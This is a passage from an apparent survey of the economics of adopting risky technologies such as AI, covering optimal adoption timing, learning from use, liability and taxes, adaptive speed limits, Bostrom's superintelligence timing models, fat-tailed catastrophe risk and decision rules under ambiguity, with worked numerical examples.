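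Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears the square root of the damage, so a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output counts only twice its output. Every sector then switches after about 30 years instead of a little over 40 at the lower growth rate, and after about 40 instead of almost 60 at the higher one. A tax on using the technology, charged before any disaster happens, can correct this. For this firm, the tax would have to start at 71% of output at the lower growth rate. At the higher rate it would have to start at five times output, which amounts to a ban.

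A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption of the new technology but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt it. The most harmful uses can also be very profitable, so that order may be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and lucrative for social media platforms. In that case, regulators can do better with what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which lets the less harmful sectors choose freely and makes the rest wait until a set date.

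All of this assumes that society learns equally fast whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They add that if early use does help people learn, society might adopt the technology in a few sectors as an experiment.

### When the evidence comes from use

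*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who can learn whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. The planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first.

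Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1, d is 4 and a payoff in the second period is worth 90% as much as one in the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt only if its belief that the technology is harmful is below 25%. If it can withdraw the technology later, full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner continues only if the news is good. Early adoption is then worthwhile as long as the belief μ is below

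(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

where δ is the 90%. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation gives a plus.) The cutoff is 38.8%. At a belief of 27%, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.08 in the first period, and accepts this because it expects to gain 0.66 in the second.

If the planner can never withdraw the technology, early adoption still reveals the harm but also makes some of it permanent. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt in the first period. In the last column, the planner learns from laboratory research instead of from use. If the technology is harmful, this research has a 50% chance of detecting the harm without any adoption.

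| Can the planner withdraw? | Belief that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning from use | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | 27% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No | 20% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| No | 27% | 0% | 45% | 0% |

If a planner can withdraw a technology, the chance to learn from its use favours adopting it earlier. If the planner cannot withdraw it, an optimistic planner adopts more slowly to avoid harm it can't undo, while a mildly pessimistic one adopts partially to learn more. Learning from laboratory research never justifies earlier adoption, because the planner gets the evidence whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to adopt slowly therefore follows largely from their assumption about learning.

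The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory evidence carries over well when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials, but poorly when people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, then help them later as a personal tutor, and a short trial would not show both effects. He also points out that being able to withdraw a technology is of little use if nothing can replace it, and recommends that governments fund several different AI designs even if one dominates the market.

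Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which a planner can still respond. His argument is much weaker for a catastrophe. In the deployment example, deploying once is worthwhile if the actor puts the probability that the technology is high-risk below 19.8%. If the actor can deploy in two successive periods and stop in between, again with δ at 90%, the limit rises only to 21.3%. The increase is small because the bad news that would make the actor stop is the catastrophe itself. Learning from use is a good reason to deploy a dangerous technology early only if that use produces warnings that fall well short of catastrophe.

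### Small trials, and who wants to run them

An actor can try to get such warnings from a trial. Suppose the actor in the deployment example can run a trial that earns nothing, carries a tenth of the risk of full deployment and reveals which kind of technology it has. It then deploys next period if the technology is low-risk. With δ at 90%, this plan is worth 0.58, against 0.39 for deploying at once. Waiting for research would be better than the trial only if the research had more than about an 80% chance of revealing the kind by next period. Even a trial that revealed the kind only half the time would be worth 0.44.

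Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this kind of testing in their 2023 working paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. As Gans describes it, developers can learn from "beta testing" without actual adoption, and can limit the cost by keeping the test as small as possible. The paper compares the private and social returns to testing under various forms of regulation.

A test can be worth much less to a company than to society. In the deployment example, a perfect test is worth 0.32 to society. A company that receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss, or 5, expects to lose only 0.2 even from deploying the high-risk kind, so the test is worth 0.02 to it. The company would therefore refuse to pay 0.1 for a test worth 0.32 to society.

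If the company were liable for the whole loss, the test's value to it would rise to 0.32. But a company can pay only what it owns. If it could pay at most 10, the test would be worth 0.12 to it. After a real catastrophe, there might also be no court to enforce the payment.

The effect of liability also depends on the company's own beliefs about the risk. Suppose the company thinks the mean risk is 3% and the regulator thinks it is 10%. Even with full liability, the company expects a payoff of 0.37 and deploys, while the regulator expects a payoff of −1.1.

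A tax charged before deployment uses the regulator's belief, but does not remove the problem. Suppose the regulator puts the risk at 5% and charges a tax equal to everyone else's expected loss, 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. A company that agrees with the regulator expects a payoff of −0.05 after tax and correctly decides not to deploy. One that puts the risk at 3% expects +0.07 and deploys, because it also underestimates its own share of the loss. The tax can also prevent a deployment that the regulator wants. If the regulator puts the risk at 4% and a company puts it at 8%, the tax of 0.6 makes the company abandon the technology.

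The right tax therefore depends on what the company believes. The regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and the company may have reason to misstate them. A compulsory test deals with the disagreement more directly, if both sides accept the result.

### A speed limit that adapts to the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works even if the regulator knows neither what a company has learned nor what it stands to gain. The uncertainty is about whether more of the technology would make society better or worse off. In each period, the company decides how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale it back down.

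A company can learn about a technology by deploying it at a larger scale or by waiting. At a larger scale and a later date, it knows everything it would have known at a smaller scale and an earlier date. The two sources of evidence can interact, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has spent enough time at a large scale. A later finding can also change how earlier results should be interpreted. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore do not assume that scaling and waiting give independent evidence.

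The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it cares less than society about harm or gains disproportionately from success. The regulator can use taxes, payments, fixed caps or any mixture of these. It judges each policy by society's expected result in the worst case, considering everything the company might know and all the incentives of this kind it might have.

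The best policy by this standard is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the project itself and had only its own evidence. It then forbids the company to go faster but lets the company go slower. The regulator updates its plan as new evidence arrives, raising the limit sooner if the evidence is favorable and holding it in place if not.

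One half of the proof shows that no policy can guarantee society more than the regulator would achieve by running the project itself, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator's own plan is the best anyone can do.

The other half shows that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. A company that stays at the limit follows the regulator's plan exactly. A company below the limit must have found a reason to hold back, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that any such reason would also justify society holding back. For example, the company that bears a quarter of the loss has a cutoff of about 17%, compared with society's 4.8%, so any risk high enough to stop the company would also stop society.

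This step is harder when decisions are spread over time, because a company might hold back today only to keep its options open, and society would lose some gains if the technology turned out to be good. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the final period to show that, at each date, society's advantage from the company's lower starting point is at least a fixed multiple of the company's own. On average, then, society does not lose when the company chooses to wait. A tax on scaling below the limit could not guarantee this, because it might make a company with no private evidence stop short of the regulator's plan.

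A regulator may announce a good policy and later want to abandon it. It may learn enough about the company to stop worrying about the cases that justified the policy, or it may have no reason to enforce the policy once the technology has reached a large scale. A company that expects the policy to be abandoned could stall or rush to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no alternative would do at least as well in every case and better in some. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best worst-case guarantee.

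Other policies with the same guarantee use the same speed limit but add payments that reward the company for moving towards it. The regulator could later do better by levelling out those payments, because a company with bad news would then be more willing to stop. The speed limit alone doesn't create this incentive to change the policy, so a regulator can adopt it without having to bind itself or its successors.

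The guarantee depends on the company being less cautious than society. A company that fears bad publicity more than society fears the harm might withhold a good technology, and a cap would not make it deploy. A company with private evidence that the risk is 10%, which is above society's cutoff but below its own, would keep deploying up to the cap. Society then does no worse than it would under a regulator with the same public evidence, but it would do better if the regulator could see what the company knows.

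Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company with no rivals, and they leave open who should set the speed limit and how anyone would monitor it. They extend the model to the case where waiting makes the technology safer as well as better understood, for example because safety researchers need time. The speed limit is still the best policy in that case, with a slower schedule if mitigation becomes harder at larger scales.

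### When people die during the delay

If waiting makes a technology safer, the actor has to weigh that gain against the harm caused by delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this comparison for AI that far surpasses human abilities. He considers only the interests of people alive today and measures the harm mainly in deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, many from ageing and disease, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure most of the causes.

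His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

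The cutoff is so high partly because the actor has no third option. In the next model it can wait while safety work reduces the risk. Waiting pays as long as a year's fall in the risk saves more expected life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. If the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, the actor should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which the risk falls. With a fall of 10% a year, this is about 19%. Some of Bostrom's results for the best delay are:

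| Fall in the risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When the starting risk is high, delays are longest if progress is slow but still useful. Very fast progress ends the wait early, and very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the danger is extreme.

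Bostrom reports that adding discounting, a better quality of life after launch and some aversion to risk does not overturn the general pattern, but this is true only where safety improves quickly. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best plan in the basic model is to launch now. Adding a 3% discount rate changes the plan to waiting 29 years. Also making life after launch twice as good changes it back to launching now, and then adding mild risk aversion changes it to waiting 4.4 years. The accepted risks are also very large. With all three additions, the same starting risk and progress of 10% a year, the best plan is to launch after about eight years, when there is still a 21% chance that everyone dies.

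In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that safety work speeds up sharply once developers have the finished system to study, so a pause at that point improves safety more than an earlier one. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. In many scenarios, developers should also finish the system sooner than they otherwise would. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause is a form of learning by waiting, but developers have to build the technology first.

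He also adds tests of the finished system. A system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r, so the tests expose very risky systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both actors gain, because they can launch early after good test results and wait after bad ones.

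The delays are short partly because Bostrom simplifies by giving everyone the same 2.5% yearly chance of death, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive are far from old age. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. At the lower rate, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year would be about eleven years instead of eight months. In reality, the best delay would be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

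The case for speed also weakens if medicine makes progress without superintelligence. When Bostrom lowers the ordinary death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He does not estimate how likely such progress is.

Most critics object to counting only people alive today. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that this choice settles the answer in advance, because it treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. The commenter expects that a politician, if asked, would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Another replies that surveys and falling birth rates give little sign that most people put the distant future ahead of their own families.

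Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future generations. In what appears to be his own further comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this stance is correct. Haggstrom is harsher in *Full Speed Ahead*, where he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

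The actor's stance greatly affects the result. As an illustration, suppose an actor cares only about humanity's long-run survival, and humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same method has the actor wait about 38 years instead of 9.4 and launch when the risk is about 1%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) considers a similar trade-off and reaches a comparable conclusion, that risks of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

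Bostrom does not claim that his results support any particular policy. A badly run pause could push development into secret or less careful projects, or happen so early that people are unwilling to pause again later, when it would help more. These dangers depend on how other actors respond, which he does not model.

### Conditions that favour each choice

The table assumes that the actor has no rivals. An actor will often face conditions from more than one column. For instance, if harm is irreversible but only wide use can reveal it, the actor can't learn what it needs to know from waiting or from a small trial, so it has to decide using its current estimate of the mean risk.

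| Condition | Favours waiting | Favours a small trial | Favours wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Research or time will probably give an answer without any use | A limited release behaves much like full use | Harm shows up only when many people use the technology |
| What happens if the news is bad | The harm is permanent or ends all further choice | The trial produces warnings while the harm is still small | The actor can withdraw quickly, and something can replace the technology |
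| Present belief about the risk | Above the cutoff, but research could bring it below | Close enough to the cutoff for a trial to change the choice | So far below the cutoff that no likely finding would change the choice |
| Effect of time on safety | Safety improves steadily without the finished system | Safety improves fastest once researchers have a system to study | Further delay would hardly improve safety |
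| Cost of delay | Small, or the gains lie mostly in the future | Moderate | Large, for example because many people die in the meantime |

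## What follows if the worst losses have no known limit?

Waiting and small trials can show an actor how likely a catastrophe is, but they rarely show how bad it would be. The deployment example fixes the loss at 20. A real actor might expect a loss of about 20 but have no grounds for ruling out 1,000 or a million. Expected utility theory still works if the probability of a loss falls fast enough as the loss grows. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that for some catastrophes the probability may fall too slowly, making the expected loss infinite.

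### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. Suppose a loss has a 1% chance of exceeding 10 units. That chance might fall by a factor of 100 with each further 10 units if the tail is thin, but only by a factor of four with each doubling of the loss if the tail is fat.

| Loss exceeds | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
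| 20 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in a million |

Weitzman calls a tail fat if the probability approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. The fat tail in the table is a power law, the standard example. Its expected loss is still finite, because a loss twice as large is only a quarter as likely. If it were half as likely, losses between 10 and 20 would add as much to the expected loss as those between 20 and 40, or between 40 and 80, and the total would grow without limit.

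Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives an example from building codes. Planners who consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. Including rarer earthquakes often changes the rule very little. But under what Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance, the distance grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres as planners include rarer earthquakes, without ever converging.

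### The dismal theorem

Weitzman compares consumption today, which he sets at 1, with consumption c about two centuries from now, after subtracting all damage from climate change. He asks how much society should give up today for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. The answer is

price = β × E[c^(−γ)]

Here β is the weight on future utility, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's model. The term c^(−γ) is the value of a little more consumption, which rises without limit as consumption, c, approaches zero. With γ at 2, an extra unit is worth a million times as much to a society living on a thousandth of today's consumption as it is to today's society.

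Society does not know how widely future consumption could vary. Weitzman represents this with an unknown scale parameter s, which sets the spread of log consumption, ln c. In the climate case, s stands loosely for how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases. Society estimates s from a finite number of observations, starting from a prior that does not depend on the units of measurement.

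If log consumption follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and society knows s, the tail is thin and the price is finite. If society has to estimate s, its forecast is an average of bell curves of many widths. Very wide curves are improbable given the data but still possible, and they account for most of the chance of an extreme outcome. The average is a Student-t distribution, whose tail follows a power law. The table shows the chance of an outcome at least 3, 5 or 10 times the estimated scale below the mean.

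| What society knows | 3 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true scale | 0.13% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10²³ |
| 101 observations | 0.17% | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 11 observations | 0.67% | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5 observations | 2.0% | 1 in 270 | 1 in 3,600 |

The last step combines this tail with the utility function. Suppose the probability density of log consumption follows a power law with exponent 10, and γ is 2. A fall to a millionth of today's consumption is then about 1,000 times less likely than a fall to a thousandth, but it makes an extra unit of consumption a million times more valuable, so it adds about 1,000 times as much to the price. Still worse outcomes add even more, so the price is infinite. If γ is above 1, expected utility is minus infinity for the same reason. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and proved it for any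 starting distribution of this general kind, not just the bell curve.

### Why more observations do not solve the problem

More observations raise the exponent of the power law, which makes extreme outcomes less likely, but the tail remains a power law. With an exponent of 10 and γ at 2, contributions to the price shrink until consumption falls to 0.7% of today's level, then grow. With an exponent of 100, they don't start to grow until consumption falls to about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's level. The price is infinite in both cases.

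Everyone would be dead long before consumption fell that far, so Weitzman adds a floor on consumption below which people die. Enough data will bring the estimated price close to the true one if the floor is fixed, but however much data there is, a low enough floor makes the price as high as one likes. The estimated price therefore depends on a floor that the observations cannot establish.

A reason to think the damage has a limit would help more than further observations of ordinary outcomes. Weitzman thinks such reasons exist for genetically modified crops, because evolution has tried countless mutations and few outcompete wild plants. He also worries less about asteroids than about climate change, because astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and past collisions. An investor who risks only part of a fortune has a limit on the possible loss from the start.

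### How special are the conditions?

Nordhaus replies that a fat tail makes the price infinite only if it is fat relative to how fast utility falls. In Weitzman's model, the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. If it applied to consumption itself, with an exponent of 3, a fall to a millionth of current consumption would be a billion times less likely than a fall to a thousandth. The value of an extra unit would be only a million times higher, so the price would be finite.

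Nordhaus estimated realistic exponents from ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for those of more than 70%. He takes 3 as representative and concludes that the theorem would require γ to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. Under the usual definition of the exponent, however, expected utility diverges when γ reaches 4, but the price of a guaranteed unit already diverges when γ is 3. With an exponent of 2.4, one of the values of γ in Jones's calculations would be enough. The record is also an imperfect guide to a global catastrophe, because a ruined country can still trade with others and receive aid.

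The two economists also disagree about the climate evidence. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, allowed for further releases of greenhouse gases, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude. Nordhaus objects that averaging the upper limits of independent studies overstates the uncertainty, because combining their data would narrow the range. He also uses ice-core records to argue for a ceiling of about 12°C. Weitzman replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the studies are better seen as different models than as samples from one model, and that a 2% chance of such warming would also disturb him.

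### Does an infinite price mean unlimited spending?

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) examines the further objection that an infinite price for the first unit doesn't justify giving up everything. Suppose γ is 2, society does not discount, and future consumption will equal today's except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will be zero. Society should then set aside only about 6% of its consumption, because even a small reserve prevents the worst outcome.

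Millner doubts that society can secure such a reserve, since any climate policy might fail. If no policy has a certain payoff, the theorem can apply to total spending as well. Suppose the probability density of warming falls as a power law with exponent g, and consumption falls as warming raised to the power d. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + d × (γ − 1)

Millner takes values of 2 for both g and d from a simple climate model and Nordhaus's economic model. With these values, γ has to be below 1.5. Using Weitzman's estimate of d, about 6.7, would lower that limit to 1.15.

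Millner accepts that the fat tails are open to doubt. An equally defensible prior for the scale parameter gives a thin tail, and physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. But the result doesn't require a fat tail. Expected utility is minus infinity if γ is at least 1 and consumption has any chance of falling to exactly zero. With such a utility function, an actor facing a risk of extinction would have an infinite loss and a risk cutoff of zero. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death at zero.

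### Limits on utility and on willingness to pay

Millner thinks the strongest objection is to the utility function. Economists adopted the usual function for convenience, and expected utility theory does not require utility to fall without limit. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise argues that it makes little sense for the value of extra consumption to rise without limit, because society would then have to give up nearly all its income to reduce emissions.

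Weitzman's floor also limits utility, and he chooses it by asking how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Let λ be the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, and let q be the chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With γ at 2, his utility function implies that society should pay up to this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

λ × q / (1 + λ × q)

For a risk of 0.5%, the share is 33% if λ is 100, which is roughly the usual estimate for one person's life. Weitzman thinks the value for civilisation as a whole is probably much higher. The share is 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000. These answers are all finite, but they differ too much to be used to set a budget.

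Millner considers a smoother utility function with a parameter that determines how bad zero consumption is. In his example, moving this parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million, while raising it above 1 makes little difference. He adds that with any limit on utility, sufficiently improbable outcomes cannot change which policy is best. Policy choices are therefore more stable than prices, but how improbable an outcome must be before it stops affecting the choice depends on the limit.

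Limiting each person's utility doesn't guarantee a limit for society as a whole. Millner shows that if people differ in how strongly they dislike risk, a few extremely cautious people can make the total fall without limit. He also objects that Weitzman's model measures average welfare and ignores deaths, although a collapse in consumption would kill people. Millner prefers to subtract a fixed level from average welfare and multiply the result by the number of people. Catastrophes count for less under this measure than in Weitzman's model.

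### Weitzman's later position

In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman described his position as a middle ground. He agreed that nobody would spend everything to avoid a climate disaster. He also wrote, and repeated in Weitzman (2011), that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about their mathematical form. He wanted economists to continue their cost-benefit studies, but to test many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers when the results depend on those assumptions.

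By 2014, Weitzman had made the claim explicitly conditional. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2014) argues that if the tail of climate damage is fat enough and γ is above 1, the insurance value of cutting emissions could in theory greatly raise the estimated cost of each tonne of carbon. This is easier to defend than the infinite price, and it leaves the size of the effect to evidence and judgement.

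### A larger loss in the deployment example

The table shows how the results of the deployment example change as the loss increases, with the gain fixed at 1 and the mean risk at 2.9%. All the results are illustrative. The last column gives the number of safe rounds needed to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the cutoff.

| Loss | Risk cutoff | Value of deploying now | Value if the technology is known to be low-risk | Safe rounds needed |
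|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 62 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −1.93 | −0.01 | 302 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −28.0 | −9.01 | 2,998 |

At a loss of 100, the actor should refuse even a technology it knows is low-risk, because the 1% risk is just above the cutoff. The test that was worth 0.32 at a loss of 20 is now worth nothing, since neither result would change the decision. The actor would need a safer technology to justify going ahead.

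Suppose instead that a catastrophe costs at least 20 and that each time a loss doubles, the probability of one at least that large halves. With no ceiling on the loss, the average is infinite and the cutoff is zero. A ceiling of 1,000 gives an average loss of 98 and a cutoff of 1.0%. Raising the ceiling a millionfold, to a billion, gives an average of 375 and a cutoff of 0.27%, about a quarter of what it was. The ceiling would affect the cutoff far more if the tail were fatter. But an actor with a mean risk of 2.9% should refuse for any ceiling above about 39, so it only needs to know that the worst possible loss is larger than that.

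### More than one catastrophe

An actor that spends heavily to prevent one catastrophe has less left for preventing others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider a society that faces several possible catastrophes, including nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, very dangerous viruses and climate change. They show that society should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing any one of them alone would be worth the cost.

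Under Weitzman's utility function with λ at 100, society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of extinction. Suppose it faces two such risks, and removing either costs 30% of whatever consumption it has left. On a scale where today's consumption with no risk scores 100, removing neither risk scores 99.00, removing one scores 99.07 and removing both scores 98.96. Removing either risk alone is therefore worthwhile, but removing both is worse than removing neither, because paying to remove the first leaves society poorer and giving up another 30% then hurts more.

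A regulator that assessed each danger separately could therefore approve a set of safeguards that costs more than it is worth. This matters mainly for safeguards that take a large share of income, because paying for a cheap one hardly changes how much welfare people lose by paying for the next.

### Should tiny probabilities of vast losses decide?

Nordhaus considers an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With the usual utility function, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻²⁰, or even 10 to the power of minus one million. Philosophers call such results fanaticism. Nordhaus considers this one unrealistic, because societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

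Unlimited losses may also fail to favour caution, because refusing a technology can be dangerous too. Suppose that not deploying leaves a chance r of an equally bad catastrophe that deployment would prevent. With a gain of B and a loss of L, the cutoff becomes

p* = (B + r × L) / (B + L)

As the loss grows, the cutoff approaches r instead of zero. If r is 0.5% and the loss is 1,000, the cutoff is 0.6%, six times its value in the table. The actor then has to compare two small probabilities and may know little about either. If both losses are infinite, expected utility cannot rank the options.

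Weitzman argues for counting small probabilities because ignoring them means setting them to exactly zero, which is no more scientific than a rough estimate. What a threshold excludes also depends on how people group the dangers. A rule that ignores risks below one in a million would ignore 5,000 separate risks of one in two million, although together they amount to 0.25%. Weitzman also points to the Cuban missile crisis, when nobody could calculate the probability of nuclear war but people were right to worry about it.

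Nordhaus infers from low spending on asteroid defence that people would pay little to avoid catastrophic risks. Millner replies that a small group makes these spending decisions and probably doesn't include the most risk-averse members of society. But if the few most risk-averse people determine society's choice, everyone else has to pay for more caution than they want, which many would find hard to justify.

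If the worst loss is finite, a decision maker can ignore tiny risks without setting their probability to zero. At a loss of 1,000, a one in a million risk reduces the value of deploying by only 0.001, so it hardly affects the decision. At a loss of a million, the same risk cancels the whole gain from deploying. People who disagree about whether to ignore a one in a million risk may therefore agree about the probability but disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be.

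Few published estimates of the risk from AI are that small. Suppose the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration treated their median forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, as the risk of deploying. At a loss of 20 or 100, the sceptics would deploy and the concerned group would refuse. At a loss of 1,000, both would refuse.

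## How can an actor decide without settling on one probability?

An actor may consult forecasters who put the risk from AI at 0.12% and at 20%, and find no good reason to adopt either figure or any particular average of them. If it can justify only a set of priors, it needs a rule for choosing between options when those priors favour different ones. The best-known argument for such rules comes from a puzzle about coloured balls.

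### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown mix. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one urn and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people don't mind which colour they name, but want to draw from the first urn either way. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits these choices. Someone who prefers the first urn for red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If they also prefer it for black, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

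Another version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| The bet wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances of winning by the same amount, so an expected utility maximiser who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". L. J. Savage had built this requirement, the sure-thing principle, into his theory.

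Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, describe ambiguity aversion as a dislike of spread in the possible probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a known 50% chance of a prize to a chance that is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between the two because both average 50%, just as the actor in a one-off deployment needs only the mean risk. Heal and Millner (2015) object that merging several models into one distribution stops decision makers from accounting for how little they trust that distribution.

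### When a range is enough

Suppose the actor in the deployment example can say only that the chance of the high-risk kind is between 5% and 30%. If that chance is π, deploying is worth 0.79 − 3.99π. This value falls from 0.59 at 5% to −0.41 at 30%, crossing zero at about 19.8%. All results for this example are illustrative.

If the range were 5% to 15%, deploying would be better under every prior, and the actor would need no special decision rule. Sunstein recommends this sort of break-even analysis to regulators. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting even if nobody can assign probabilities within that range.

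The range from 5% to 30% includes the break-even point, so it doesn't determine whether the actor should deploy. The actor could treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of 17.5% and makes deploying worth 0.09. Sunstein calls this approach, known as the principle of insufficient reason, arbitrary because an actor with no information has no more reason to assume equal chances than any others. The economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping the status quo unless a change is better under every prior. Under that rule, the actor should not deploy a new technology but should keep the same technology if it is already in use.

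### Planning for the worst prior

Under maxmin expected utility, an actor calculates the expected utility of each option under every prior and judges the option by the lowest result:

V(option) = min over P in C of E_P[u(option)]

Here C is the set of priors, and E_P is the average under prior P. The rule explains Ellsberg's choices. Red wins with probability 1/3 under every prior, while black might never win. "Black or yellow" always has a 2/3 chance, but "red or yellow" might have only 1/3.

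Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences the rule represents. They kept most of the standard consistency conditions and changed two. Under the first, an actor that is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, someone facing the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which colour to name, and then has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colours in the urn. Under the second, mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportions, must not change which option the actor prefers. Expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, not only a sure one.

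An actor that uses maxmin values deployment at −0.41 and refuses. This rule is less strict than the older maximin rule, which compares the worst outcomes. The worst outcome of deploying is −20 whenever the risk is above zero, so an actor using maximin would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit also gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds whatever a company might know.

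According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst results of the other options hardly acceptable. A choice about a technology that might cure many diseases would not meet the second condition, because the possible gains matter a great deal. Sunstein adds that avoiding the worst case can be very costly, rule out "miracles", and create uncertain dangers of its own.

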